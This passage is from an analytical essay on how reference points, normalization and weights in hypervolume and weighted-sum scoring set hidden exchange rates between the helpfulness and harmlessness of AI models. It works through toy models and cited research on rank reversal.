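| A, B, C, E | (40.5, −3.5) | 49.5 × 63.5 = 3,143.25 | 27.5 × 75.5 = 2,076.25 | 9.5 × 93.5 = 888.25 | A |

(D scores 28 in its comparison, and E scores 38.25 in its own.)

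D is very unhelpful, so adding it lowers the reference point's helpfulness coordinate from 46 to 2. C was only 4 points above the reference point on helpfulness and is now 48 above it, which removes most of C's disadvantage. Adding E, which is very harmful, does the same for A on harmlessness, so each useless model helps the good model that shares its weakness.

The rule causes the tie between A and C in the first row. With two attributes, if the most helpful model is also the least harmless and the most harmless is also the least helpful, the rule gives each of them 1.1 times the range on one attribute and 0.1 times the range on the other. Their products are therefore always equal, however good or bad the trade between them is.

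A rank reversal occurs when adding or removing a third model changes the order of two others. It violates a condition that social choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rank reversals also affect comparisons between sets, which is how Lee and colleagues use their rule. Suppose one method offers A and B and another offers B and C. On their own, they score 396 and 402. If a third method contributes D, they score 1,540 and 2,217, so the second method still scores higher. If it contributes E instead, they score about 3,473 and 2,247, and the first method scores higher.

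A researcher might add an old baseline for completeness and unintentionally change which of two newer methods comes first. Someone who wanted a particular result could also get it by choosing the baselines. Min–max scaling with the origin as the reference point has the same weakness. In the example, it also ranks B first among A, B and C, C first after adding D, and A first after adding E.

### Keeping the ends of a front

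Researchers working on evolutionary algorithms commonly advise placing the reference point slightly beyond the nadir point to ensure that the extreme solutions count. Auger and colleagues showed in 2009 that this often fails, and that for some fronts no finite reference point works.

Their theorem applies to the best arrangements of settings described in the previous section. On that section's curved front, where harmlessness equals 100 − *h*²/100, the most cautious setting is at (0, 100). Raising helpfulness from 0 to 1 lowers harmlessness by only 0.01 points. However far away the reference point is, a small enough move from this end adds more area through helpfulness than it loses through harmlessness, so the best arrangement never includes the most harmless setting. With eleven settings and a reference point at (−10, −10), the most cautious setting in the best arrangement would be at about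 (11.5, 98.7). If harmlessness is the percentage of safe answers, that setting gives 1.3 harmful answers per hundred, while the most cautious setting on the front gives none.

At the other end, (100, 0), the front is steeper, and a finite reference point can be enough to include that end. Auger and colleagues' bound guarantees that the most helpful setting is included if the reference point's harmlessness coordinate is below −200. That is far more than "slightly beyond" the front's nadir point, (0, 0). On ZDT1, a standard test problem with scores from 0 to 1, one end can never be included, and their bound guarantees the other only for a coordinate beyond 3.

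Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2018), in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, found that researchers had not agreed on how far "slightly" beyond the nadir point should be. For the same test problem, published studies had used the nadir point and points 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% larger. To test the effect, they searched for the best arrangements of 50 solutions from five reference points. For a triangular front with three attributes, the four points beyond the nadir point all gave the same arrangement. For an inverted triangle, all the solutions lay inside the front when the reference point was the nadir point, but nearly all lay on the edges when it was ten times as far out. With five attributes, a reference point 10% beyond the nadir point was too close for the solutions to cover the whole triangular front, though it had been far enough with three.

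Their own rule assumes that, to be fair, solutions spread evenly over an entire straight front should receive a high hypervolume and each contribute about the same amount. With two attributes, the rule places the reference point beyond the nadir point by the gap between neighboring solutions in each attribute. For evenly spaced models at (90, 60), (70, 75) and (50, 90), the gaps are 20 and 15, so the reference point is (30, 45), and each model contributes 20 × 15 = 300. Eleven evenly spaced settings have ten gaps, so the margin is 10% of the range. Lee and colleagues happen to use eleven settings and a 10% margin for their two-attribute comparisons, although their range comes from all the methods together rather than from one straight front.

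This is a better reason for a margin than habit. But the fairness is between points on a front, and counting every part of the front equally is still a value judgment. A developer who expects most users to need cautious settings, or who thinks mistakes in those settings are worse, has no reason to accept that judgment. The rule also loses its justification on curved fronts, where the best spacing is uneven.

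In a later talk, *Fair Performance Comparison of Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, Ishibuchi shows three sets of solutions to a problem with four attributes. Each set can come out best, depending on the reference point. One set lies only inside the front and another only on its boundary. Ishibuchi recommends reporting results from several reference points, just as researchers report several measures.

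### A ranking that stayed the same

Sometimes moving the reference point doesn't change how methods rank. In *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Sung (2025) tested ways of compressing many reward signals into a few. One task was controlling traffic lights with sixteen rewards, one for the waiting time in each lane, and another was landing a simulated spacecraft with five rewards. They compared their method with four others, using three reference points for the traffic task and two for the landing. Within each task, the five methods ranked in the same order from every reference point, with theirs first.

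The size of the winner's lead did change with the reference point. In the traffic task, the three reference points were set at −10,000, −20,000 and −40,000 on every reward. The winner's hypervolume was 8.6 times the runner-up's with the nearest point, 2.5 times with the next and 1.5 times with the farthest. In the landing task, the lead fell from 8 times to about 4.2. Ratios like these are hard to interpret with many attributes. If one model were only about 14% farther from the reference point than another on each of sixteen attributes, its hypervolume would be 8.6 times as large.

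This is evidence that not every hypervolume ranking is fragile. A method with a large lead across most of the front should stay first under many choices of reference point. But Park and Sung moved all sixteen coordinates by the same amount in the traffic task, and all but one of the five in the landing task. The reversals among A, B and C came from moving one attribute's coordinate much more than the other's. If both coordinates move down equally from (0, 0), A always stays first. A harder test would change the coordinates one at a time.

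### Which reference points can someone defend?

One option for the reference point is the worst possible score on each attribute. It doesn't depend on which models are being compared, and every model with a positive score on both attributes gets some area. The worst score is zero for percentages, but many reward models have no lowest score.

What a score of zero percent means depends on which prompts the test includes. Suppose harmlessness is the percentage of prompts that receive a safe answer, and half the prompts are so easy that every model answers them safely. If the testers remove those prompts, the harmlessness scores of A, B and C change from 60, 72 and 90 to 20, 44 and 80. Measured from (0, 0), C now has the largest hypervolume, 4,000, against 2,992 for B and 1,800 for A. These are exactly twice the hypervolumes measured from (0, 50) before the change. Removing the easy prompts therefore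 has the same effect on the ranking as moving the reference point to (0, 50), although the reference point stayed at (0, 0) and no model behaved differently.

The reference point can also be the status quo, such as the base model in *APEX*. Hypervolume then has a clear meaning, because it counts only improvements over what people already have. The disagreement point in bargaining theory, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree, plays a similar role. But a model that falls below the status quo on any attribute scores zero, whatever it gains elsewhere. If B is the current product, A and C both score zero, because each is worse than B on one attribute. That makes sense if users are entitled to keep what they have on every attribute, but less sense if the current product scores low on safety. With a status quo of (80, 40), only A has a positive score. B and C score zero despite being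 much safer, because neither is more helpful than the current product.

The third candidate is a minimum acceptable standard, such as a harmlessness of 50. This fits the interpretation of hypervolume as the chance of meeting a random user's standards. Under that interpretation, the reference point is the lowest standard any user has, and evidence about users could help set it. If standards are spread evenly from 40 to 100 for helpfulness and 50 to 100 for harmlessness, A satisfies 16.7% of users, B 20.5% and C 13.3%. A regulator or developer could also set the standard on behalf of people outside the conversation, and others could dispute the reasons for it.

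But a minimum standard is a reason to reject models that fall below it, and using it as hypervolume's reference point also sets the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness for the models that pass. With the reference point at (0, 50), a point of harmlessness is worth 90 points of helpfulness for a model at (90, 51), but only 9 for A at (90, 60). Someone might believe that a harmlessness of 49 is unacceptable without accepting those exchange rates. They could use the standard only to exclude models, then measure the rest from another point. A harmlessness standard of 50 excludes E and leaves the other four. A then ranks first if they are measured from (0, 0), but C ranks first if they are measured from (0, 50).

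## How does putting scores on a common scale set an exchange rate?

A reference point sets where measurement starts on each attribute. Adding scores also requires deciding how big one unit is on each attribute, because raw scores often come in unrelated units. Normalization rescales the scores before they are combined. This sets the size of each unit, and therefore an exchange rate between attributes, even if the weights are equal.

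### Five ways to rescale a score

In the formulas below, *x* is a model's score on one attribute. The minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the models in the comparison.

| Method | Rescaled score | Size of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max | (*x* − min) ÷ (max − min) | the range, max − min |
| Standard score | (*x* − mean) ÷ SD | the SD |
| Fixed range | (*x* − *L*) ÷ (*U* − *L*), with *L* and *U* chosen in advance | *U* − *L* |
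| Relative to a baseline | *x* ÷ *x*₀, where *x*₀ is the baseline model's score | *x*₀ |
| Percentile rank | share of the other models that score lower | varies along the scale |

The first four methods all divide the score by a unit, and some subtract a constant first. If the units are *u*ₕ for helpfulness and *u*ₛ for harmlessness, the equal-weight sum is *h* ÷ *u*ₕ + *s* ÷ *u*ₛ, plus a constant that is the same for every model. One more point of harmlessness adds 1 ÷ *u*ₛ and one more point of helpfulness adds 1 ÷ *u*ₕ, so

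points of helpfulness that one point of harmlessness is worth = *u*ₕ ÷ *u*ₛ

With min–max scaling or standard scores, this is the ratio of the two spreads. The more the compared models differ in helpfulness, the less each point of helpfulness counts. (Unequal weights multiply the rate by the ratio of the weights.)

Models A, B and C score (90, 60), (68, 72) and (50, 90) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness scores span 40 points and the harmlessness scores 30, so under min–max scaling a point of harmlessness is worth 40 ÷ 30 = 1.33 points of helpfulness. A gets 1 + 0 = 1.00, B gets 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 and C gets 0 + 1 = 1.00. Standard scores give a rate of 1.327, which is just low enough to put A ahead of C, by 0.13 to 0.12. A fixed range of 0 to 100 on both attributes gives a rate of 1, and A wins clearly. Percentile ranks produce a three-way tie. They have no constant rate, because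 overtaking the next model counts the same whether it is one point ahead or twenty.

The min–max tie between A and C is no evidence that they are equally good. Min–max scaling always gives 1 + 0 to a model that is the most helpful and least harmless in a comparison, and 0 + 1 to one that is the least helpful and most harmless. A would also tie with a model at (89, 90) if only those two were compared, although that model scores just one point lower on helpfulness and 30 points higher on harmlessness. Standard scores have the same defect when only two models are compared.

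### How a third model changes the rate

Adding either of the weak models, D at (10, 55) or E at (45, 5), changes the spreads and therefore the exchange rate:

| Models compared | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Rate | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 30 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | A and C |
| A, B, C, D | 80 | 35 | 2.29 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.50 | C |
| A, B, C, E | 45 | 85 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 1.30 | 1.11 | A |

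Adding D doubles the helpfulness range, which halves the value of each helpfulness point and hurts A, the most helpful model. Adding E nearly triples the harmlessness range, which hurts C. With standard scores, the effect is almost the same. The exchange rate is 2.18 after adding D and 0.56 after adding E, and the same models win. D also favored C, and E favored A, when they moved hypervolume's reference point.

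Using a weak model as the baseline has the opposite effect. If scores are relative to E, the rate is 45 ÷ 5 = 9, and C beats A by 19.1 to 14.0. If they are relative to D, the rate is 10 ÷ 55 = 0.18, and A beats C by 10.1 to 6.6. A very harmful model therefore makes harmlessness count for less when it widens the range, but for more when it serves as the baseline.

Ranges can also determine what a stated preference means in training. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-2 7B for different preferences between helpfulness and harmlessness. They found the highest and lowest reward on each attribute in a dataset of about 160,000 prompts with responses. They then represented each preference as a line through score space, starting from the point that combines the two highest rewards, and used the 100 high-scoring examples closest to that line in the first stage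 of training. For a 50:50 preference, the line runs toward the midpoint of both ranges, so moving along it gives up the same share of each range. One response with an unusually low harmlessness score would tilt this line, so that an "equal" preference would mean giving up more harmlessness for each point of helpfulness given up.

### Is every point worth the same?

Under a fixed unit, raising harmlessness from 98 to 99 counts as much as raising it from 60 to 61. If harmlessness is the percentage of prompts that get a safe answer, each one-point increase prevents one harmful answer per hundred prompts. Weighting these increases equally makes sense if every harmful answer does the same damage, independently of the others.

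It makes less sense if attackers can keep trying. Suppose an attacker makes ten independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. Raising harmlessness from 98 to 99 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 18.3% to 9.6%. Raising it from 60 to 61 cuts that chance only from 99.4% to 99.3%. By this standard, the step from 98 to 99 is worth about 80 times as much as the step from 60 to 61.

A curved rescaling can express such a view. It keeps the order of the scores but makes a point worth more in some parts of the scale than in others. One example counts how many times the failure rate has halved:

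*g*(*s*) = log₂(100 ÷ (100 − *s*))

Going from 98 to 99 adds 1 on this scale, while going from 60 to 61 adds 0.037. A curve like this never changes which models dominate which, so comparing models by dominance can't help us choose between the curve and a straight line. That choice has to be based on the effects of the harmful answers.

Switching from a success rate to a failure rate can have a similar effect. It makes no difference in a sum, because subtracting the failure rate is the same as adding the success rate and subtracting 100, but it can reverse the ranking in a ratio. Dividing helpfulness by the failure rate gives 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 for A, 68 ÷ 28 = 2.43 for B and 50 ÷ 10 = 5.00 for C. Multiplying helpfulness by the success rate, as hypervolume from (0, 0) does, ranks them in the opposite order. With the ratio, a point of harmlessness is worth 2.25 points of helpfulness for A and 5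 for C, and the rate grows without limit as failures approach zero. A nearly useless model at (5, 99) would tie with C, because 5 ÷ 1 = 5.00.

Unlike rescaling, scoring harm by severity adds information that a success rate leaves out. Suppose someone applied ROK-FORTRESS's severity multipliers of one, two and three to whole answers, and A's 40 harmful answers per hundred were all mild while B's 28 were all moderate. A would total 40 and B would total 56, so A would dominate B by being better on both attributes. The multipliers are also value judgments, since they make one of the most severe details as bad as three mild ones.

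### Hypervolume and curved scales

Hypervolume avoids part of this problem. Its rankings don't change under a straight-line rescaling, which means multiplying an attribute's scores by a positive constant and possibly adding another constant, as long as the reference point is rescaled the same way. Multiplying changes every hypervolume by the same factor, and adding a constant doesn't change the distances between the models and the reference point.

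Curved rescaling can change the rankings even if the reference point is rescaled in the same way. On the halving scale, the harmlessness scores of A, B and C become 1.32, 1.84 and 3.32, and zero stays zero. The set of A and B had a larger hypervolume than the set of B and C on the original scale, but it has a smaller one on the halving scale (154 compared with 199). The original scale assumes that users' random minimum standards for harmlessness are spread evenly, while the halving scale assumes they are concentrated near 100.

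*Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Tu, Gandy and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which two fronts swap rank after a nonlinear rescaling. The paper points out that hypervolume implicitly treats a linear change in one objective as equivalent to a linear change in another. It adds that people who design and benchmark optimization methods typically overlook this assumption. In one of the paper's tests, on a chemical reaction, Tu and colleagues took logarithms of the yield and the environmental impact.

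Tu and colleagues' search method chooses each experiment by how much information it is expected to give about the best available trade-offs. They prove that this expected information stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the objectives. A search can therefore be independent of the scale, but its measured performance still depends on the scale if the measure is hypervolume. When they repeated their comparisons on other scales, the performance of every algorithm changed, although theirs tended to stay among the strongest.

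One way to choose a curve openly is to ask the decision maker for it. *Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) describes desirability functions, which convert each objective into a desirability between 0 and 1. Some optimization methods then calculate hypervolume from the desirabilities instead of the original scores. The scores become comparable because somebody has judged how desirable each level is. Min–max scaling also produces numbers between 0 and 1, but without that judgment.

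### The dispute over rank reversal

Decision analysts have argued since the 1980s about whether adding an option should be able to reverse the order of two others. The argument began with Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a widely used decision method. Its users compare options two at a time on each criterion and state how many times better one is than the other. AHP turns these judgments into priorities that add up to 1 on each criterion, multiplies them by the criteria's weights and adds the results for each option.

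In *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, Belton and Gear (1983) showed that adding an option could reverse the order of existing ones. They proposed dividing each priority by the highest one instead of by the sum. In *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, Saaty and Vargas (1984) responded that reversals can be legitimate and gave an example in which the proposed remedy failed. Belton and Gear answered that their procedure causes no reversal if the user adjusts the criteria's weights to match.

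*Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 2003) illustrates the mechanism with two equally weighted criteria, efficiency and cost. Option P is three times as good as option Q on efficiency but half as good on cost. The example then adds a third option, R, which is twice as good as P on efficiency but only an eighth as good as Q on cost.

| Options and unit | P | Q | R | Order of P and Q |
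|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q, divided by the sum | 0.54 | 0.46 | – | P first |
| P and Q, divided by the best | 0.75 | 0.67 | – | P first |
| P, Q and R, divided by the sum | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | Q first |
| P, Q and R, divided by the new best | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Q first |
| P, Q and R, divided by the old best | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.06 | P first |

Adding R doubles the best efficiency score, so dividing by the new best halves the value of P's advantage. Keeping the old unit preserves the order of P and Q and puts R first overall, whereas both recalculated units put Q first.

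Saaty accepted the old unit as right for some decisions but held that reversals are correct in others. In one of his examples, a woman slightly prefers one of two hats, learns that the shop has many copies of it, and buys the other. If she were choosing between computers, she would still buy the one she liked best. *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) gives the principle that reversal is legitimate when it matters that the preferred option is unique. Another case is a factory with a fixed capacity, where a new product takes capacity away from the old ones.

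For most people, choosing an AI model is more like choosing a computer. Copies could matter to a company that wants a backup supplier, because A may be worth less to it if the backup fails in the same way. But D and E are not copies of anything, and they don't compete with A for a fixed supply of helpfulness. A buyer who sees E might learn that a harmlessness score of 60 is better than it seemed. That is useful information about the market, but one more harmful answer still does as much damage as before.

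Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, dismisses Belton and Gear's evidence on other grounds, arguing that people's pairwise judgments contain errors, so the resulting priorities are only estimates and cannot establish a reversal. Errors may explain some reversals in practice, but A, B and C change places even when their scores are exact.

*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes the problem to treating normalization and weighting as separate steps, and avoids it by linking them. The same repair works for min–max scaling. When D doubles the helpfulness range from 40 to 80, doubling the weight on helpfulness cancels the change. The weight on harmlessness must be multiplied by 35 ÷ 30, or about 1.17. A and C then tie again, with B behind them. But this keeps the original exchange rate, which came from the spreads of A, B and C.

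Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, recommend normalizing in ways that don't depend on the set of options, for instance with absolute reference values. Their own example shows that the scores assigned to judgments can also change a ranking. NASA had astronauts compare possible features of a planned lunar space station, then scored "more important" as 2 and a tie as 1. When Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and replaced the 2 with a 6, a room table overtook trash removal for third place, although the astronauts' answers were the same. When the priorities were derived with the geometric mean instead, the two features tied under both scores.

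### Equal say for theories and attributes

Moral philosophers face a related problem. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might score each option under every theory, multiply each score by the probability that its theory is right, and add up the results. But different theories have no obvious common unit. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) examine ways to construct one in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Range normalization makes the gap between the best and worst options' scores equal for all theories, as min–max scaling does for attributes. Variance normalization gives every theory's scores the same variance, as standard scores do for attributes.

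They test normalization methods by "equal say", the principle that theories a person considers equally probable should have equal influence on that person's decisions. They argue that range normalization fails this test. In their example, Sophie gives 1% probability to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Giving both theories equal ranges makes a lie as bad under the first as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under the second. Sophie then should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. The absolutist theory has so much influence because it puts almost every option at one end of its range or the other, while most options differ little on the utilitarian scale. Giving the theories equal variances instead reduces this advantage.

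MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments for equalizing variance. One treats a theory's scores for *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Theories that score all options the same have no influence on decisions, and form a straight line in this space. A theory's influence is then its distance from the line. Since that distance is proportional to the standard deviation, equal influence requires equal variance. This result depends on using Euclidean distance. If distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports equal ranges.

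The other argument draws on the study of voting power. It starts from complete uncertainty about how a person's confidence is divided among theories. If one theory then becomes slightly more probable, the person's choices should improve by that theory's standards, and by the same amount whichever theory it is, which only variance normalization guarantees.

The main objection to giving theories equal say is that some may have more at stake than others. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that a person can suffer unfair treatment but "one cannot be unfair to a theory." If little is at stake according to a theory, its scores should reflect that. The three disagree among themselves about whether equal say reveals how theories truly compare. They still defend it as a way to stop very improbable theories with enormous stakes from deciding everything, and to reach decisions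 if no true comparison exists.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all probable. A collaborator on the project writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed," because the search produced no clearly best method.

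MacAskill and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that their approach could combine incommensurable goods, such as the wellbeing and environmental effects of a development program. Their case against scaling by range does apply to attributes. If twenty models have harmlessness scores spread evenly from 60 to 90, adding one model at 5 makes the range 2.8 times as large but the standard deviation only 1.9 times. Standard scores are therefore less sensitive to a single outlier than range-scaled scores, though the outlier still nearly halves the value of a harmlessness point.

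Equal say is harder to justify for attributes than for theories. Giving theories equal say keeps a person neutral about which one is true, but helpfulness and harmlessness are not rival theories, and most people think both matter. Suppose three models score 90, 70 and 50 on helpfulness and 98, 98.5 and 99 on harmlessness. Under both range and variance normalization, a point of harmlessness is worth 40 points of helpfulness, because the one-point spread in harmlessness gets as much influence as the 40-point spread in helpfulness. Someone worried about persistent attackers might accept that rate. But if the harmlessness scores were 60, 80 and 100 instead, a point of harmlessness would be worth only one point of helpfulness, even if that person was just as worried about attackers.

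MacAskill and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad normalization is more useful. Narrow methods rescale within each decision, while broad methods use one scale for all the decisions a person might face. They prefer broad methods, partly because narrow ones can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices. Min–max scaling over the compared models is narrow, and with three attributes it can produce such cycles. A broad version for AI models could take each attribute's spread from a large, fixed collection of models, so that adding D or E to a comparison would not change the exchange rate. The rate would still depend on which models developers had happened to build.

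A fixed range avoids this if its ends come from judgments about help and harm. Suppose someone sets the range at 0 to 100 for helpfulness and 50 to 100 for harmlessness. Equal weights then mean that raising harmlessness from 50 to 100 is worth as much as raising helpfulness from 0 to 100. The exchange rate is 2 points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness, and C wins. People who disagree with the result can dispute that comparison directly.

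## What does a weight mean, and are equal weights neutral?

In decision analysis, once someone has fixed the range of each attribute, an attribute's weight is the value of moving from the bottom of its range to the top, compared with the same move on the other attributes. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is a classic account of the theory. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe weights as scaling factors or "exchange rates" that bring scores on separate criteria to a common scale. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls these rates value trade-offs and identifies 12 common mistakes in setting them.

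If the weights are *w*ₕ and *w*ₛ and the widths of the ranges are *R*ₕ and *R*ₛ, then

points of helpfulness that one point of harmlessness is worth = (*w*ₛ ÷ *w*ₕ) × (*R*ₕ ÷ *R*ₛ)

"Safety matters more than helpfulness" means only that harmlessness has the larger weight. How many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth also depends on the range used to normalize each score. Suppose harmlessness gets 55% of the weight and helpfulness 45%. If both ranges run from 0 to 100, a point of harmlessness is worth 1.22 points of helpfulness, and model A, which scores 90 on helpfulness and 60 on harmlessness, beats model C, which scores 50 and 90. If the ranges are instead those of models A, B and C, which span 40 points of helpfulness and 30 of harmlessness, a point of harmlessness is worth 1.63 points of helpfulness, and C wins.

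A person who cares a great deal about safety can reasonably give it a small weight if all the models being compared are about equally safe. Morton and Fasolo make this point with flats in London. Space may be very important to a buyer, but if every flat is cramped, the difference between the largest and smallest matters little.

### Swing weighting

The simplest way to get weights is to ask people how important each attribute is. Morton and Fasolo call this approach naive, and add that they regard such questions as meaningless and "refuse to answer them." Swing weighting asks about the ranges instead. For models A, B and C, it works like this:

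1. Imagine a model with the worst score on each attribute, here (50, 60).
2. Decide which attribute to raise to the top of its range first: helpfulness from 50 to 90, or harmlessness from 60 to 90. Suppose the answer is harmlessness. That swing gets 100 points.
3. Judge the other swing against it. Suppose raising helpfulness is worth two thirds as much, or about 67 points.
4. Divide each figure by the total, which gives weights of 0.6 for harmlessness and 0.4 for helpfulness.

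A point of harmlessness is then worth 2 points of helpfulness. C scores 0.60, B 0.42 and A 0.40.

The question in step 2 is the same as the choice between A and C, because raising one attribute from (50, 60) gives either (90, 60) or (50, 90). So with two attributes and these ranges, swing weighting can't help anyone who is stuck on that choice. It's more useful with many models or attributes, where a few judgments about swings settle many comparisons.

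A second method, trade-off weighting, serves as a check. The person says how far harmlessness would have to rise from 60 to be worth as much as raising helpfulness from 50 to 90. Someone with an exchange rate of 2 should say 80, since 20 points of harmlessness are worth 40 of helpfulness. If they say 75, the implied rate is 2.67, and they have a discrepancy to consider before anyone ranks the models.

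### Do people adjust their weights?

When the ranges change, the weights have to change too. The following table shows what happens when someone with an exchange rate of 2 adds one of the weak models to the comparison, either D at (10, 55) or E at (45, 5). The last two columns show the result if that person keeps the weight on harmlessness at 0.60.

| Models compared | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Correct weight on harmlessness | Exchange rate if it stays at 0.60 | Winner if it stays at 0.60 |
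|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | C |
| A, B, C, D | 80 | 35 | 0.47 | 3.43 | C |
| A, B, C, E | 45 | 85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | A |

After adding D, this person should put less than half the weight on harmlessness, even though their view of safety hasn't changed. After adding E, they should put nearly four fifths on it. If they don't adjust the weight, they end up with A, which they like less than C.

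Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested in two experiments whether people give an attribute a larger weight when its range is wider, as they should if other things are equal. The experiments compared direct importance ratings, trade-off weights and swing weights. The direct importance ratings did not change with the range. Morton and Fasolo, who also cite a 1993 experiment by von Nitzsch and Weber, conclude that swing and trade-off questions do better than importance ratings, though people still adjust their weights less than the theory requires.

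Partial adjustment may not be enough. If someone moved only halfway from 0.60 to 0.79 after adding E, the exchange rate would be about 1.2, and A would still win.

Importance ratings may still measure something real. Morton and Fasolo report a colleague's claim that these ratings agree closely with swing and trade-off weights if each scale runs from a level people recognize as "neutral" to one they recognize as "good," but they knew of no direct test. If the claim is true, it is another reason to use fixed ranges with meaningful endpoints.

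### Equal weights in practice

Equal weights are often the default when nobody wants to defend unequal ones. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest*, adjust a language model's internal representations to improve its answers on those three qualities. They summarize the results as

Avg = (WR + TI − SS) ÷ 3

WR is the percentage of answers that win on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4o. TI is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, as a percentage. SS is the percentage of answers that a safety classifier marks as unsafe. Kashyap and colleagues call the average a "coarse summary." They also base their conclusions on the separate scores, because the scales and judges differ.

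Their results show why the caution is needed. With Llama-2-7B as the starting point, the average rose from −3.4 to 56.5:

| Version | WR | TI | SS (lower is better) | Avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.5 | 19.3 | 42.0 | −3.4 |
| Adjusted for harmlessness only | 49.3 | 33.5 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| Adjusted for all three | 98.0 | 98.9 | 27.3 | 56.5 |

The three scores have equal weights, but the fall in unsafe answers accounts for only 8% of the improvement from the first row to the last. The other two scores simply moved much further. The version adjusted for harmlessness gives about a fifth as many unsafe answers as the one adjusted for all three, yet its average is less than half as high. It would rank first only if a point of SS counted for more than about 5.2 points of WR or TI. (The 56.5 also combines scores from different answers. When Kashyap and colleagues scored a single answer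 on all three qualities, the average was 54.6.)

Public rankings use more elaborate weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists those for version 5.0.1 of the testing firm's Intelligence Index:

| Category | Weight | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | 25% | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
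| Science | 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | 25% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Each of the four categories counts for a quarter of the index, but this equality depends on how the firm grouped the tests. If the nine tests had equal weights instead, knowledge work would count for a third of the index and each of the other categories for 22%. None of the nine tests measures how a model responds to harmful requests, so harmlessness in that sense has a weight of zero. Leaving it out is reasonable for an index of intelligence, but it matters to anyone who uses the index to choose a model.

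Some of the exchange rates are easy to work out. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, makes up 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations (confident false answers). A one-point gain in accuracy therefore offsets a two-point rise in the hallucination rate. The ratio was the same in June, when version 4.1 weighted the two scores at 8% and 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

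Other rates depend on the scale. AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, is scored in Elo, a rating system from chess based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000, so 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index, as much as 7.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench. If the scale ran from 1,000 to 2,500 instead of from 500 to 2,500, the same 100 Elo points would be worth 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, even though the published weights would be unchanged. The firm says it may update the range as models improve.

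Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* also describes indexes for particular professions, which weight capabilities by how often they appear in real tasks. In finance and accounting, for example, multi-step office work gets 30% and business knowledge 25%. This gives the weights an empirical basis, but it rests on the assumption that frequent tasks matter more than rare ones. A harmlessness weight based on frequency would be tiny because few users ask for help with a weapon, no matter how bad the result is when a model provides it.

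### How splitting and correlation change what counts

Splitting an attribute into several tests increases its total weight if every test counts equally. With one helpfulness score and one harmlessness score, each from 0 to 100, A wins with a total of 150, while B and C each total 140. Suppose a developer replaces the harmlessness score with two, one for dangerous advice and one for abusive language, and each model gets its old harmlessness score on both. The totals are now 210 for A, 212 for B and 230 for C, so C wins. Splitting helpfulness into coding, writing and mathematics would instead give helpfulness more weight. A developer who counts many capability tests and one safety test equally also gives capability more weight, perhaps only because capability tests were easier to find.

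Similarly, according to Morton and Fasolo, when people assign weights by judgment, splitting a criterion into parts tends to raise the total weight they give it. Morton and Fasolo attribute this to a general tendency to spread weights fairly evenly over whatever categories are listed.

Correlation between tests also affects how much each one influences the final ranking. Suppose an index gives five tests 20% each. Four measure capability and have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, while the fifth measures safety and is uncorrelated with them. If all five have the same spread, safety accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the index, because a model that does well on one capability test usually does well on all four.

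When attributes conflict, one of them can even be negatively correlated with the total. Among models A, B and C, the equal-weight total has a correlation of 0.89 with helpfulness and −0.80 with harmlessness. The safer models tend to score lower, even though a point of harmlessness adds as much to the total as a point of helpfulness.

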